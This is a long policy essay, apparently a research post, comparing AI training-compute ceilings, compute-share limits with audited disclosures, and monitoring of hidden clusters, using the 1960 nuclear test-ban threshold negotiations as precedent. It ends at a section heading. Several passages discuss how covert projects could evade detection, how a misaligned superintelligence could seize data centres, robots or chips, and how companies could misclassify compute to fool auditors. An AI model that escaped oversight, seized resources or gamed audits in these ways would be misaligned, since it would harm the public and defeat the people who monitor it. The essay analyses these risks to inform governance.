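MIRI agrees that today's frontier models aren't dangerous in the relevant sense. But it argues that their record doesn't show how far away the danger is, and that the same number of FLOP will produce a more capable model later. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues use, a run at the ceiling would match the largest runs of 2025 after a little under six years. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent such improvement, but some restricted research will probably continue, and a low ceiling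 gives governments time to notice it.

Recent evidence supports the part of the answer about algorithms. The pseudonymous *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that most of its recent frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Even so, a harmless run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 is poor evidence that the same amount will be harmless in 2027, because developers can now do much more with less compute. Anyone arguing from a clean record would have to make the case again every year, with new models.

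The objection is stronger when it concerns the losses a ceiling would cause. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities and would hurt industry and financial markets. As a precedent for limits below the existing level, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. But those governments knew what a battleship could do, whereas nobody knows what level of AI training is dangerous. A government's decision to accept the ceiling therefore depends heavily on how likely it thinks catastrophe is. For anyone who shares MIRI's estimate of the risk, the losses are easily worth accepting. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand would probably want a much higher ceiling, even with the same monitoring.

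### Covert projects under Plan S and Plan A

The name Plan S, for the long halt, comes from AI Futures Project, which uses it for one of four alternatives to its own Plan A. The plan is often associated with MIRI, whose draft is a detailed proposal of this type. In April 2026 MIRI called its preferred course "Off Switch and Halt" and described it as the most viable way to avoid catastrophe. In this course, humanity first builds the ability to shut AI development down.

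If the main concern is who is ahead, a halt looks more vulnerable to covert projects. In one branch of the Plan A scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The covert project has about half a percent of the declared researchers' computing power, and it falls further behind as they add chips. Under a halt, the declared frontier stays where it is. The same project could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over two days, and every improvement it made would be a gain on everyone else. After ten years of failed negotiations about how to restart, even 100,000 hidden chips might give their owner the most capable AI in the world.

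MIRI worries less about who is ahead than about whether anyone builds a superintelligence at all. Scher and colleagues stress that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's stock. If a covert project builds a misaligned superintelligence, the declared developers' larger supply of chips helps little unless they also have a trustworthy AI that can contain it.

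A halt would also leave a covert AI with fewer resources than Plan A, which leads to a world full of data centres and robots that such an AI could try to take over. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that with so much compute available, a single project could secretly go through an intelligence explosion and reach superintelligence within a week. Fear of this could tempt others to start their own explosion first. How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous AI development would have been without Plan A. If extinction was already 99% likely, a faster explosion could hardly add to the danger, but if it was 10% likely, the added danger could be large.

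Some supporters of Plan S would go further than MIRI and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. A covert project would then struggle to replace its chips as they wore out, and an AI it built would have few other chips to seize. MIRI's draft provides only part of this protection because it keeps existing chips in service and lets production continue under monitoring, although the governing council could limit how many chips are made each year.

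The plans also differ in what a covert project could learn from everyone else. Plan A makes research public on the assumption that monitors will know about every cluster large enough to use it dangerously. backslashN thinks Anthropic's figures undermine this assumption. Worryingly, about 3,200 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in a year with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. MIRI's restrictions on research would at least deny a covert project new methods, but not the methods that developers already have, which were enough to train most of the Claude models of 2026.

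Two governments would have to be very afraid of AI to sign such an agreement. That fear might keep them from cheating, but it would also lead them to agree on a lower ceiling, and each could still gain an advantage by secretly going a little above it. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement might fail in this way. Leaders might have to choose whether to let a suspected covert project continue or to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. Even if better detection never raised the ceiling, it would make leaders less likely to face that choice and help them judge whether their suspicion was justified.

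## The case for prohibiting only what can be detected

MIRI would accept a ceiling that inspectors can't fully enforce. An older principle in arms control holds instead that a treaty should ban only what the parties can police, and that they should widen the ban as detection improves. For AI training, this would mean setting a high ceiling while monitoring is weak, because inspectors could catch only the largest secret runs. Governments could then lower the ceiling as monitoring improves.

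In February 1960, the US government proposed a treaty on this principle to limit nuclear tests. Christian Herter, the Secretary of State, had explained the reasoning to the British Foreign Secretary that January in a letter sent as *Telegram 5562 to London* (1960), published in Foreign Relations of the United States. Herter opposed any promise to stop explosions that were too small to police. He argued that such a promise would weaken the principle that disarmament agreements need adequate control, and that the Soviet Union could carry out small tests, confident that the signals were too faint to justify an inspection.

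### Why small explosions looked like earthquakes

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating an end to nuclear tests in Geneva since October 1958, and had suspended their tests while they talked. Monitors could recognise an explosion in the air by its sound, its radio signal and its radioactive debris, and one in the ocean by sound travelling through the water. But when an explosion is deep underground, the rock traps its debris, and the only signals that reach a distant station are seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

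*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the one method of telling explosions from earthquakes that Western experts accepted in 1958. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, the ground at some stations drops first. A clear drop at any station therefore ruled out an explosion. With a small event, however, the first wave often emerges so gradually from the background noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved. Monitors then had an event that was probably an earthquake but might be a bomb. US officials admitted in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) that they did not expect seismic evidence alone to prove that an event was an explosion, so somebody would have to visit the site.

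The size of explosion that monitors could identify also depended on how many stations the parties would accept. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how a conference of experts haggled over the number in the summer of 1958. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations worldwide. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton explosions, each with the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, would take about 650. The experts settled on 170 to 180 stations, with which they expected to recognise about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion.

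They had data from only one underground test. After further American tests that October, US officials concluded that the planned system would be reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to ban only tests in the atmosphere, while President Eisenhower still hoped for a complete ban.

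### What magnitude 4.75 meant

In January 1960 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, offered a middle course. The treaty would ban underground explosions whose seismic signal exceeded magnitude 4.75 and leave smaller ones legal for the time being. American scientists converted magnitude into explosive yield with roughly this formula:

magnitude = 3.9 + ⅔ × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons, slightly more than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Kistiakowsky's group also estimated how many Soviet earthquakes would exceed each possible threshold in an average year, and how many of those the monitoring system would fail to identify. Their figures are attached to a note by Spurgeon Keeny, an official in the science adviser's office (Keeny, in *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny*).

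| Magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Soviet earthquakes a year above this size | Unidentified, with a worldwide network | Unidentified, with stations only in the US and USSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 110 | 32 | 3 | 8 |
| 5.00 | 43 | 59 | 8 | 27 |
| 4.75 | 19 | 105 | 25 | 70 |
| 4.50 | 8 | 185 | 95 | 150 |
| 4.25 | 3.3 | 335 | 245 | 300 |
| 4.00 | 1.45 | 580 | 490 | 545 |

Moving the threshold from 5.00 to 4.50 would cut the largest legal explosion to about a fifth of its size, but a worldwide network would leave twelve times as many events unidentified. At 4.00, monitors would fail to identify most of the events they recorded.

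The yields were much less certain than the table suggests. According to the minutes of a meeting on 8 January, *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Kistiakowsky said that Soviet scientists interpreted the same American test data to mean that the threshold would limit them to about two kilotons, while the Americans would feel free to test at ten or more. Seismologists later found that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries seismic waves better. The same threshold would therefore have limited Soviet tests there to about a quarter of the yield allowed in Nevada.

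Defining the ban by an explosion's signal also had the odd result that a large test would be legal if it was concealed well enough. Douglas Dillon, the Acting Secretary of State, pointed out at the meeting that a 30-kiloton test in a muffling cavity would be allowed if its signal stayed below the limit.

Kistiakowsky's paper called a threshold of 4.75 a compromise and said the choice wasn't primarily technical. A higher threshold would legalise explosions that monitors could probably control, and would leave little reason to have inspectors. A lower one would require too many inspections and give testers more reason to dig cavities. The Defense Department wanted 5.00, partly, it said, to leave room for developing weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission also preferred 5.00 but would accept 4.75. So although the principle was to ban whatever monitors could detect, the agencies that wanted to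 keep testing also had a say in what counted as detectable.

### Inspections, and a clause to lower the threshold

*Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals* (1960) contains a draft instruction to the American negotiators for a meeting on 19 January. If the two sides could agree on criteria for recognising earthquakes, inspectors would visit 20% of the seismic events above magnitude 4.75 that remained unidentified. If they couldn't agree, inspectors would visit 10% of all the events the system located above that magnitude. Officials expected either formula to produce between 10 and 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union.

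When the United States presented the proposal in Geneva on 11 February, it had raised the shares to 30% of unidentified events or 20% of located ones. These shares match the table, since with stations only in the nuclear powers' own territory, 30% of 70 unidentified events and 20% of 105 located events both come to 21. The American delegation spoke of about 20 inspections a year.

Setting inspections as a percentage of unidentified events had the advantage that their number would fall automatically as identification improved. Kistiakowsky's paper described this as an incentive for the Soviet Union, which disliked inspections, to improve the system and to have stations built in China, close to Soviet earthquake zones. The rule for AI would give companies a similar incentive to improve monitoring, because they would be allowed larger training runs.

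The draft instruction also said that the "treaty should provide for lowering threshold as system capabilities are improved." The improvement could come from better instruments, better criteria or more inspections. Another passage referred to lowering "or eliminating" the threshold, and the Atomic Energy Commission recommended deleting those two words. Thomas Gates, the Defense Secretary, disliked the emphasis on the United States being able to do better later, because it implied that the first offer was too weak.

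The draft didn't specify who would decide that detection had improved, or by what test. The Defense Department suggested that the commission running the system study its performance and recommend higher or lower thresholds. Each change would have needed unanimous consent, so any one party could have blocked it.

In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1960) said the plan would immediately end all nuclear tests in the atmosphere and oceans, tests in space as far out as the parties could agree on effective controls, and underground tests "which can be monitored." Joint research would then allow the ban to extend to the rest.

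### Project Vela and the limits of research

The Defense Department had already begun a research programme of this kind, Project Vela. Its plans in May 1960 included new equipment for seismic stations around the world and about eleven nuclear and chemical explosions, some in cavities to test Latter's theory. Explosions at a known time and place would show scientists what a bomb looked like on their instruments.

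But a nuclear explosion for seismology can also teach weapons designers something. Soviet scientists objected that some of the planned explosions, of only 100 or 500 tons, looked suspicious because the United States was interested in small battlefield weapons. The American negotiators first offered to let observers see the devices from the outside, but the Soviet Union demanded to look inside them and to be able to veto individual explosions. In July the United States proposed that all three countries put outdated weapons into a common pool, where the others could open them. The Soviet delegation refused to contribute, since it planned no explosions of its own. The Americans would not fill the pool alone, and they postponed the nuclear part of the programme. According to Jacobson and Stein, the Kennedy administration offered in 1961 to let Soviet scientists examine American devices without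 asking for anything in return.

The President's own science advisers shared some of the Soviet suspicion. They worried about a plan to use a site where tunnels near the explosion already contained extensive tests of weapons effects. In an undated presentation that Herter forwarded in *Letter From Herter to McCone*, they wanted the programme's nuclear explosions to serve only useful seismic experiments. If the two sides couldn't agree on safeguards, the advisers preferred to use only chemical explosives, even though these would teach them much less about cavities. They thought it would be unfortunate if a programme meant to clear the way for a test ban restarted weapons tests.

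In the same presentation, the advisers said they expected two years of research to help them identify smaller explosions. But they warned that there would still be some yield below which nobody could tell an explosion from an earthquake, and that by then somebody might have invented better ways to hide one. The government would have better information, but it would still face "a purely political decision" about whether to accept possible evasion below that level, press for a more extensive control system, or resume small tests.

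If a treaty may prohibit only what monitors can detect, and some training always escapes detection, the ban can keep widening but will never be complete. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the treaty will eventually lead to a complete ban.

### How the Soviet Union answered

The chief Soviet negotiator, Semyen Tsarapkin, asked at once whether tests below the threshold would be legal. Told that they would be, he called the plan an invitation to renew the arms race. His government formally rejected it on 16 February because it wanted a ban on all tests. Nikita Khrushchev had conceded in January that some underground explosions would be hard to detect, but he argued that any country caught cheating would cover itself with shame.

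On 19 March the Soviet Union changed its position and offered to sign a treaty with the 4.75 threshold and join the research, provided that everyone also stopped testing below the threshold while the research went on. The treaty would ban the tests that monitors could detect, with a temporary promise not to conduct smaller ones. McCone opposed the offer. Deputy Defense Secretary James Douglas argued that opening the Soviet Union to inspectors was worth more than further tests, and CIA director Allen Dulles added that a freeze would preserve the American lead.

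Eisenhower sided with them. He would accept a pause of agreed length that each government declared separately. But a note to *Draft Paper with Eisenhower's Revisions* (1960) records that he couldn't commit the United States beyond 20 January 1961, when his term ended. The Western powers also agreed that inspectors could investigate suspicious events above or below the threshold.

Jacobson and Stein judge that the parties had an acceptable framework for a treaty by 12 May. They still disagreed about the number of inspections, the length of the pause, which the Soviet Union wanted to last four or five years, and what would happen if the research ended without success. The Western governments wanted to be free to test again in that case. Tsarapkin feared that a party could obstruct the research, let the time run out and then announce that it was free to resume. If the science advisers were right,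 some explosions would be undetectable whatever anyone did, so a government that wanted to resume testing could always use them as a reason.

The talks never settled this. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the Paris summit collapsed over it two weeks later. On 27 May Tsarapkin announced that the Soviet Union would carry out no research on its own territory. In July his government finally proposed a number of inspections, three a year, against the American 20. The Kennedy administration kept the 4.75 threshold in its proposals of 1961 and offered a three-year pause to match the research, but the Soviet Union now wanted three administrators with equal rights, instead of one, to run the control system. It resumed atmospheric tests on 1 September. The next year the United States dropped the threshold, partly because magnitude was so hard to determine, and went back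 to seeking a complete ban with inspections.

Vela had meanwhile made inspections less necessary. By August 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union each year, down from the 25 to 70 predicted in the January 1960 table. They reduced their demand to eight to ten inspections. But in January 1963 the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko argued that if the United States could halve its quota, the old one had never had any foundation (*Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*). He had a point, although the Soviet offer of two or three inspections was also a political choice.

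### The treaty of 1963

In July 1963 both sides gave up on banning underground tests. The treaty they signed on 5 August banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It set up no inspections or control organisation, so each country would rely on what it could observe for itself. This was the simplest form of prohibiting only what can be detected, with no threshold for underground tests and no clause for lowering one. Governments did not add a limit on underground explosions until 1974, when they set it at 150 kilotons.

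The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development, because testing moved underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had made an extensive underground programme a condition of their support. Over the next three decades, Richards and Zavales write, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground explosions, roughly one a week.

Detection soon improved far more than American officials had expected. Seismologists discovered that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions that send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the number was about zero. Decoupling also proved difficult. By 1965 the United States had spent more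 than $3.2 million on a cavity for a test of just 100 tons and hadn't started building it.

By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard that the United States had demanded for a complete ban in 1963, but full negotiations on such a ban began only in 1994. By then the laboratories and the armed forces had relied on underground tests for a generation. A clause like the one in the 1960 draft might have forced governments to reconsider the threshold much sooner, though it would not have been enough if one government could still veto the change.

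### A ceiling that binds only honest parties

For AI, the principle means that the ceiling should be no lower than the amount of training someone could do undetected. If the smallest hidden cluster that monitors can find within a year is 1,000 H100-equivalents, a slightly smaller one could secretly perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so the ceiling should be at least that high. If monitors learned to find clusters of 100 H100-equivalents, governments could lower the ceiling to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 10^24 FLOP ceiling that MIRI proposes would be too low in both cases.

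If two governments agree to 10^24 anyway and one cheats with a cluster just too small to find, the other falls behind without knowing it. Under a ceiling of 3 × 10^25, the government that complied could openly match anything the hidden cluster did. So a ceiling too low to police may protect only against parties that keep their word, and it gives the others a lead. Herter objected to an unpoliced pause for much the same reason.

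The pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 gives this some support. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, it had a long series of tests ready, and an American panel concluded that much of the preliminary research was done during the pause. American laboratories, meanwhile, hadn't even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like preparation. But the Soviet Union gained this advantage by preparing and then openly withdrawing. A ban limited to detectable explosions would have allowed the same thing, just as a high ceiling on AI training would not stop a government from preparing to exceed it.

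Even a poorly enforced ceiling can still slow a developer who cheats. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes less than two weeks on 100,000 declared chips. If the treaty forbids that run, the developer has to do it in secret, and on a cluster just below 1,000 H100s it would take more than three years.

The prospect of being caught can deter a cheat even when detection is unreliable. Keeny made this argument against the Defense Department, which wanted inspectors to be able to visit every unidentified event above its threshold. He wrote that a country would need a series of secret tests to gain a real military advantage, so deterrence didn't require complete coverage. If inspectors chose 20% of suspicious events at random, a country that carried out ten secret tests would have an 89% chance of a visit to at least one of them. Keeny expected inspectors to do better than random, because American officials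 could use secret intelligence to choose the sites, and the Soviet Union couldn't know how much of it they had. But an inspection still had to find something, and several members of Congress concluded that the chance of finding anything was close to zero.

Someone cheating on an AI treaty might need only one successful training run. But a hidden cluster has to stay hidden for as long as the run lasts, whereas an explosion is over in an instant. If monitors had even a 20% chance of finding the cluster each year, they would have about a 49% chance of finding it within three years. Evidence can also turn up later, from a defector or a suspiciously good model. For such evidence to prove a violation, the treaty has to forbid the run itself. If it forbade only what monitors could see at the time, it would have the same gap as the 1960 proposal, under which a well-muffled explosion was legal.

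Governments would still face the choice that the science advisers described, since some clusters will probably always be too small to find. The reasonable choice depends on what a cheat could do with undetected training. In 1960 the nuclear powers already had large arsenals, so a few secret tests of small weapons would have changed little. A secret training run matters much more if it can produce a dangerous model by itself. Unlike a nuclear explosion of a given yield, a training run of a given size also becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

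## The case for limiting shares of compute instead of the largest run

Algorithms improve because people, and increasingly AI models, run experiments. Most experiments are far smaller than the run that produces a finished model, so a ceiling on the size of single runs doesn't restrict them. A company with 100,000 H100s could do about 3,100 runs of 10^24 FLOP each in a year without exceeding even MIRI's ceiling. Some people who want to slow AI down would therefore limit the share of a company's compute that goes into improving AI, whatever the size of each run.

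*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* estimates that final training runs take about 10% of the compute that AI companies use for research and development (R&D). The rest goes to work such as experiments, generating training data and running AI systems that do research. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a reasoning model can also gain new abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer before it answers.

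Models also do a growing part of the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR thinks AI doing AI research probably explains most of the increase. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR overestimated AI's contribution, because a company whose researchers become more productive has reason to buy them more compute. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the speed-up from 80% to less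 than half. A ceiling on the largest run would barely restrict either cause, since models doing research and the experiments themselves can run on chips that are never used for a large run.

If governments delay large runs while research continues, they create what Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls a "software overhang". If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a company that waits a year for approval can achieve with its run what would have taken three times the FLOP a year earlier. Progress then arrives in a burst, and a rival may have stolen the unused methods in the meantime. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* raises the same objection to six-month pauses. A pause makes matters slightly worse if the burst comes when society most needs time to prepare.

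MIRI's draft deals with this by restricting research itself, which means policing ideas, whereas a limit on shares of compute is meant to slow research by policing only chips.

### From a log of jobs to a published share

In mid-November 2026, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing AI meant or how to do it. The same week, Larsen and Dean (2026) published a fairly specific answer for the AI Futures Project, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Under their proposal, AI companies would regularly publish how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The group calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. The companies would then move compute away from work that makes models more capable.

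Each company would start by logging every job on its chips, measured in GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the version on the proposal's own website, lists what each record would contain. A research job's record would name the owner, chip type, code and data. It would also link to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents the job started, so an auditor could follow a chain of automated research. The record of a job that serves a customer would include the account, the model, the amount of text, whether the company trains on the result, and the transcript, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one.

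The company would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to draw and has many edge cases. They give an example of how a company's shares might change.

| Use of compute | Before pacing | After pacing |
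|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company might publish these shares every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 5% of the compute in that category actually went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 79% chance of including some of it, although somebody would still have to recognise it from the description.

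According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm both that the compute they can see is allocated as claimed and that there is no compute they can't see. Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that auditors should have the same access as a privileged employee, and that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement brings real legal liability. They expect that liability to make chief executives check their companies' numbers.

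The August version relied less on sorting. It set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, and required companies to publish the code and results of the safety research. A company that used the 25% for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing their best models and methods on compute whose results they have to publish. Auditors could approve exceptions.

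### What a 15% limit would do

A company would have to cut its capabilities work by a factor of 4.4 to get from 66% to 15%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up Plan A or Plan S.

The estimate probably comes from the AI Futures Model, the simulation that the group used to project the effects of its August version. A hand calculation gives a similar figure. Larsen earlier estimated that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, a 4.4-fold cut makes it about three times slower, so six months of progress take eighteen, a delay of a year. But if the company still has eighteen months of full-speed progress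 ahead of it, the delay is three years, so the length of the delay depends heavily on how close the explosion is.

A slowdown of about three times also fits the formula that Tadepalli uses, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With labour unchanged, cutting compute by a factor of 4.4 roughly halves the rate of progress. But AI systems that do research also need compute. If they did all the labour, and it fell by the same factor, progress would be 4.4 times slower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models an even closer link between compute and progress, in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. The model assumes that better software alone cannot cause an explosion in AI progress, an assumption the paper calls contestable. If such an explosion is possible,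 a limit on compute shares would probably slow progress less than these figures suggest.

Another drawback of a constant share, which Lifland and colleagues concede, is that most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. They most want to go slowly late in the explosion, when the danger is greatest and AI can help with safety research. One remedy is a deployment lag, which bars companies from using their newest models for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a limit on shares as similar or slightly better, but recommends ideally combining the two. The limit slows progress at once, and the lag has more effect later on. IFP would instead have companies move resources away from automated research only after a specified activity crossed a risk threshold.

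An economic model raises the possibility that delaying capabilities does little in itself to reduce risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Only the second delays capabilities. When Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving compute from customers early on lowers it to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. However, the model limits how long any capability may be delayed and how much service customers may lose. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than either source of compute provides in a model of this kind. Gan's result is still a good reason to care where the freed compute goes. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers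 receive 32 of the 46 percentage points freed, while safety and other non-capabilities research gets seven.

### A share of a growing total

Under a 15% limit, a company that doubles its total compute can also double its capabilities research. If its compute doubles every year, capabilities work that is cut from 66% to 15% of the total returns to its original size in a little over two years. A company could also buy more chips for its customers partly because every hundred chips would let it use fifteen more for capabilities. For the same reason, it would gain from exaggerating the power of old chips that serve customers, which is presumably why Dean and Larsen want the conversion ratios published. These problems matter little if the limit is meant to last only a year.

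For a longer slowdown, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* has the better design. It proposes a hard cap on total R&D compute, with a progressive tax below the cap. The cap could rise at a chosen rate, and a ceiling on single runs would remain as a backstop against evasion. But the "dry tinder" that Davidson objects to in Plan A would remain under any limit on how companies use their chips, since the chips serving customers could go back to research almost immediately.

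### Setting the limit when the audit is wrong

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only publishes its shares has little to gain from misreporting them, but a limit gives it a strong motive to do so. Two of their main concerns are that a company could use compute outside the company or class capabilities work as something else. Either can happen without anyone intending to lie, because staff under pressure to meet a target will tend to resolve doubtful cases in the company's favour. Dean and Larsen think additional measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6%, even under this pressure.

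The most natural reading is six percentage points of the company's total compute, since the disclosures express everything else as a share of that total. Other possible readings lead to different limits.

| What the 6% is a share of | Most capabilities work possible under a reported 15% | Reported limit that keeps the true share to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| All the company's compute | 21% | 9% |
| Compute reported as anything other than capabilities work | 20.1% | 9.6% |
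| Compute reported as capabilities work | 15.9% | 14.2% |

On the first reading, a company that exploited the whole error would cut its capabilities work by a factor of only 3.1 instead of 4.4. By the same rough scaling, a delay of twelve months would shrink to about eight. A government that wanted the full year would have to set the limit at 9%, and companies that reported honestly would lose six percentage points of research because others might misreport.

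This justifies permitting more training as monitoring improves. If auditors reduced the error from six points to three, the government could raise the reported limit from 9% to 12%, and the true share still couldn't exceed 15%. With an error of fifteen points or more, no reported limit above zero could guarantee that the true share stayed at or below 15%.

The same audit would be nearly useless for enforcing a ceiling on single runs. For a company with a million H100s, 6% of total compute is 60,000 chips, which could perform about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in a year using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. That is nearly twice the highest proposed ceiling and almost two thousand times the lowest.

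### Chips that nobody logs

Company disclosures don't cover a government's hidden cluster, and the government can devote all of it to capabilities. Lifland and colleagues call chips outside an agreement "dark compute". They think auditors inside companies would be enough for domestic rules, but that an international version would need hardware such as network taps.

If the limit is meant to control the pace of the frontier, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents hardly matters, because it is 0.1% of the compute of a company with a million. But if a hidden cluster is big enough to train something dangerous, which is what MIRI worries about, the danger remains even if honest companies keep to their shares. Limiting shares therefore doesn't reduce the need to search for hidden clusters.

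Rivals with visible chips may be a bigger concern for the US government. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. If American companies limited capabilities work to 15% of their compute and Chinese companies spent 66% of theirs on it, the Americans would still use about twice as much in total. However, if three American companies split that total equally, each would have less than a Chinese project that pooled all the Chinese companies' compute, which is one of the objections Parrack considers.

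### Warning without a ceiling

Daley, writing for *War on the Rocks*, considers a less demanding agreement, in which the United States and China would continue developing AI but monitor each other closely enough to reduce the danger of surprise. Daley calls this "a weaker bargain than a capability cap" and seems to regard it as easier to reach, because neither government has to accept a limit on what it builds. In Daley's test case, each side must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Failing to declare such a run is a violation, but the agreement doesn't limit how large a declared run can be.

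A declaration of this kind would miss most experiments, for the same reason that a ceiling does. Governments that wanted warning of an intelligence explosion might do better to exchange compute disclosures. If a company's capabilities share jumped from 20% to 60%, the other side would have a strong reason to ask why, even though no rule forbade the jump. The warning has to come early, because once somebody has trained and copied the model, news of the run is "information, not a warning", as Daley puts it. Disclosures every two weeks are probably frequent enough for an explosion that takes a year, but not for one that takes a week.

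Dropping the ceiling frees governments from restraint, but they still bear the burden of inspection. Daley warns that even a series of aggregate reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better AI. Disclosures every two weeks are such a series. Daley proposes designing channels that separate proof of compliance from all other information, and letting the inspected side check what the channels collected. Daley admits that whether this can work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

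Both governments would also have to doubt that a lead in AI would last. If the leader expects its advantage to become permanent, a warning mainly helps its rival respond. The US has nine times China's AI compute, so its government may well see itself as the leader, which would give it less reason to sign than China. And if American companies published their disclosures anyway, China would get much of the warning without giving anything in return.

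## Whether finding smaller clusters justifies a higher ceiling

A government that can't see what its rivals are doing has an obvious reason to want a low ceiling, but a low ceiling is also the hardest kind to police. Suppose a country hides 10,000 H100s, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at about the smallest cluster that satellites reliably find, and nobody notices. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, the cluster's output in a year is

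10,000 × 10^15 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 300 times a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which the cluster would reach in roughly 28 hours. It would need more than three years to reach a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. Monitors who miss clusters of this size therefore can't enforce the low ceiling, but they have a fair chance of enforcing the high one. Even monitors who could find clusters a tenth as big couldn't enforce the low ceiling.

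Arms control negotiators faced the same problem. Around 1960 Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who soon became President Kennedy's science adviser, drew a curve showing how much inspection a disarmament treaty needs at each level of permitted arms. The treaty needs little inspection while arsenals are large, but the amount rises steeply as they shrink. A government that hides 20 extra missiles gains 2% if the treaty allows each side 1,000, but ends up with three times its rival's force if the treaty allows each side ten. Applied directly to AI, Wiesner's curve implies that governments with weak monitoring should permit a lot of training and lower the ceiling later, which was also the idea behind the American test-ban proposal of 1960.

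But the curve assumes that hidden missiles are equally dangerous whatever the treaty permits. That assumption doesn't hold for hidden chips, because what a cheat can do with 10,000 of them depends partly on what everyone else has learned from legal training. This could justify the rule.

### Keeping secret training harmless

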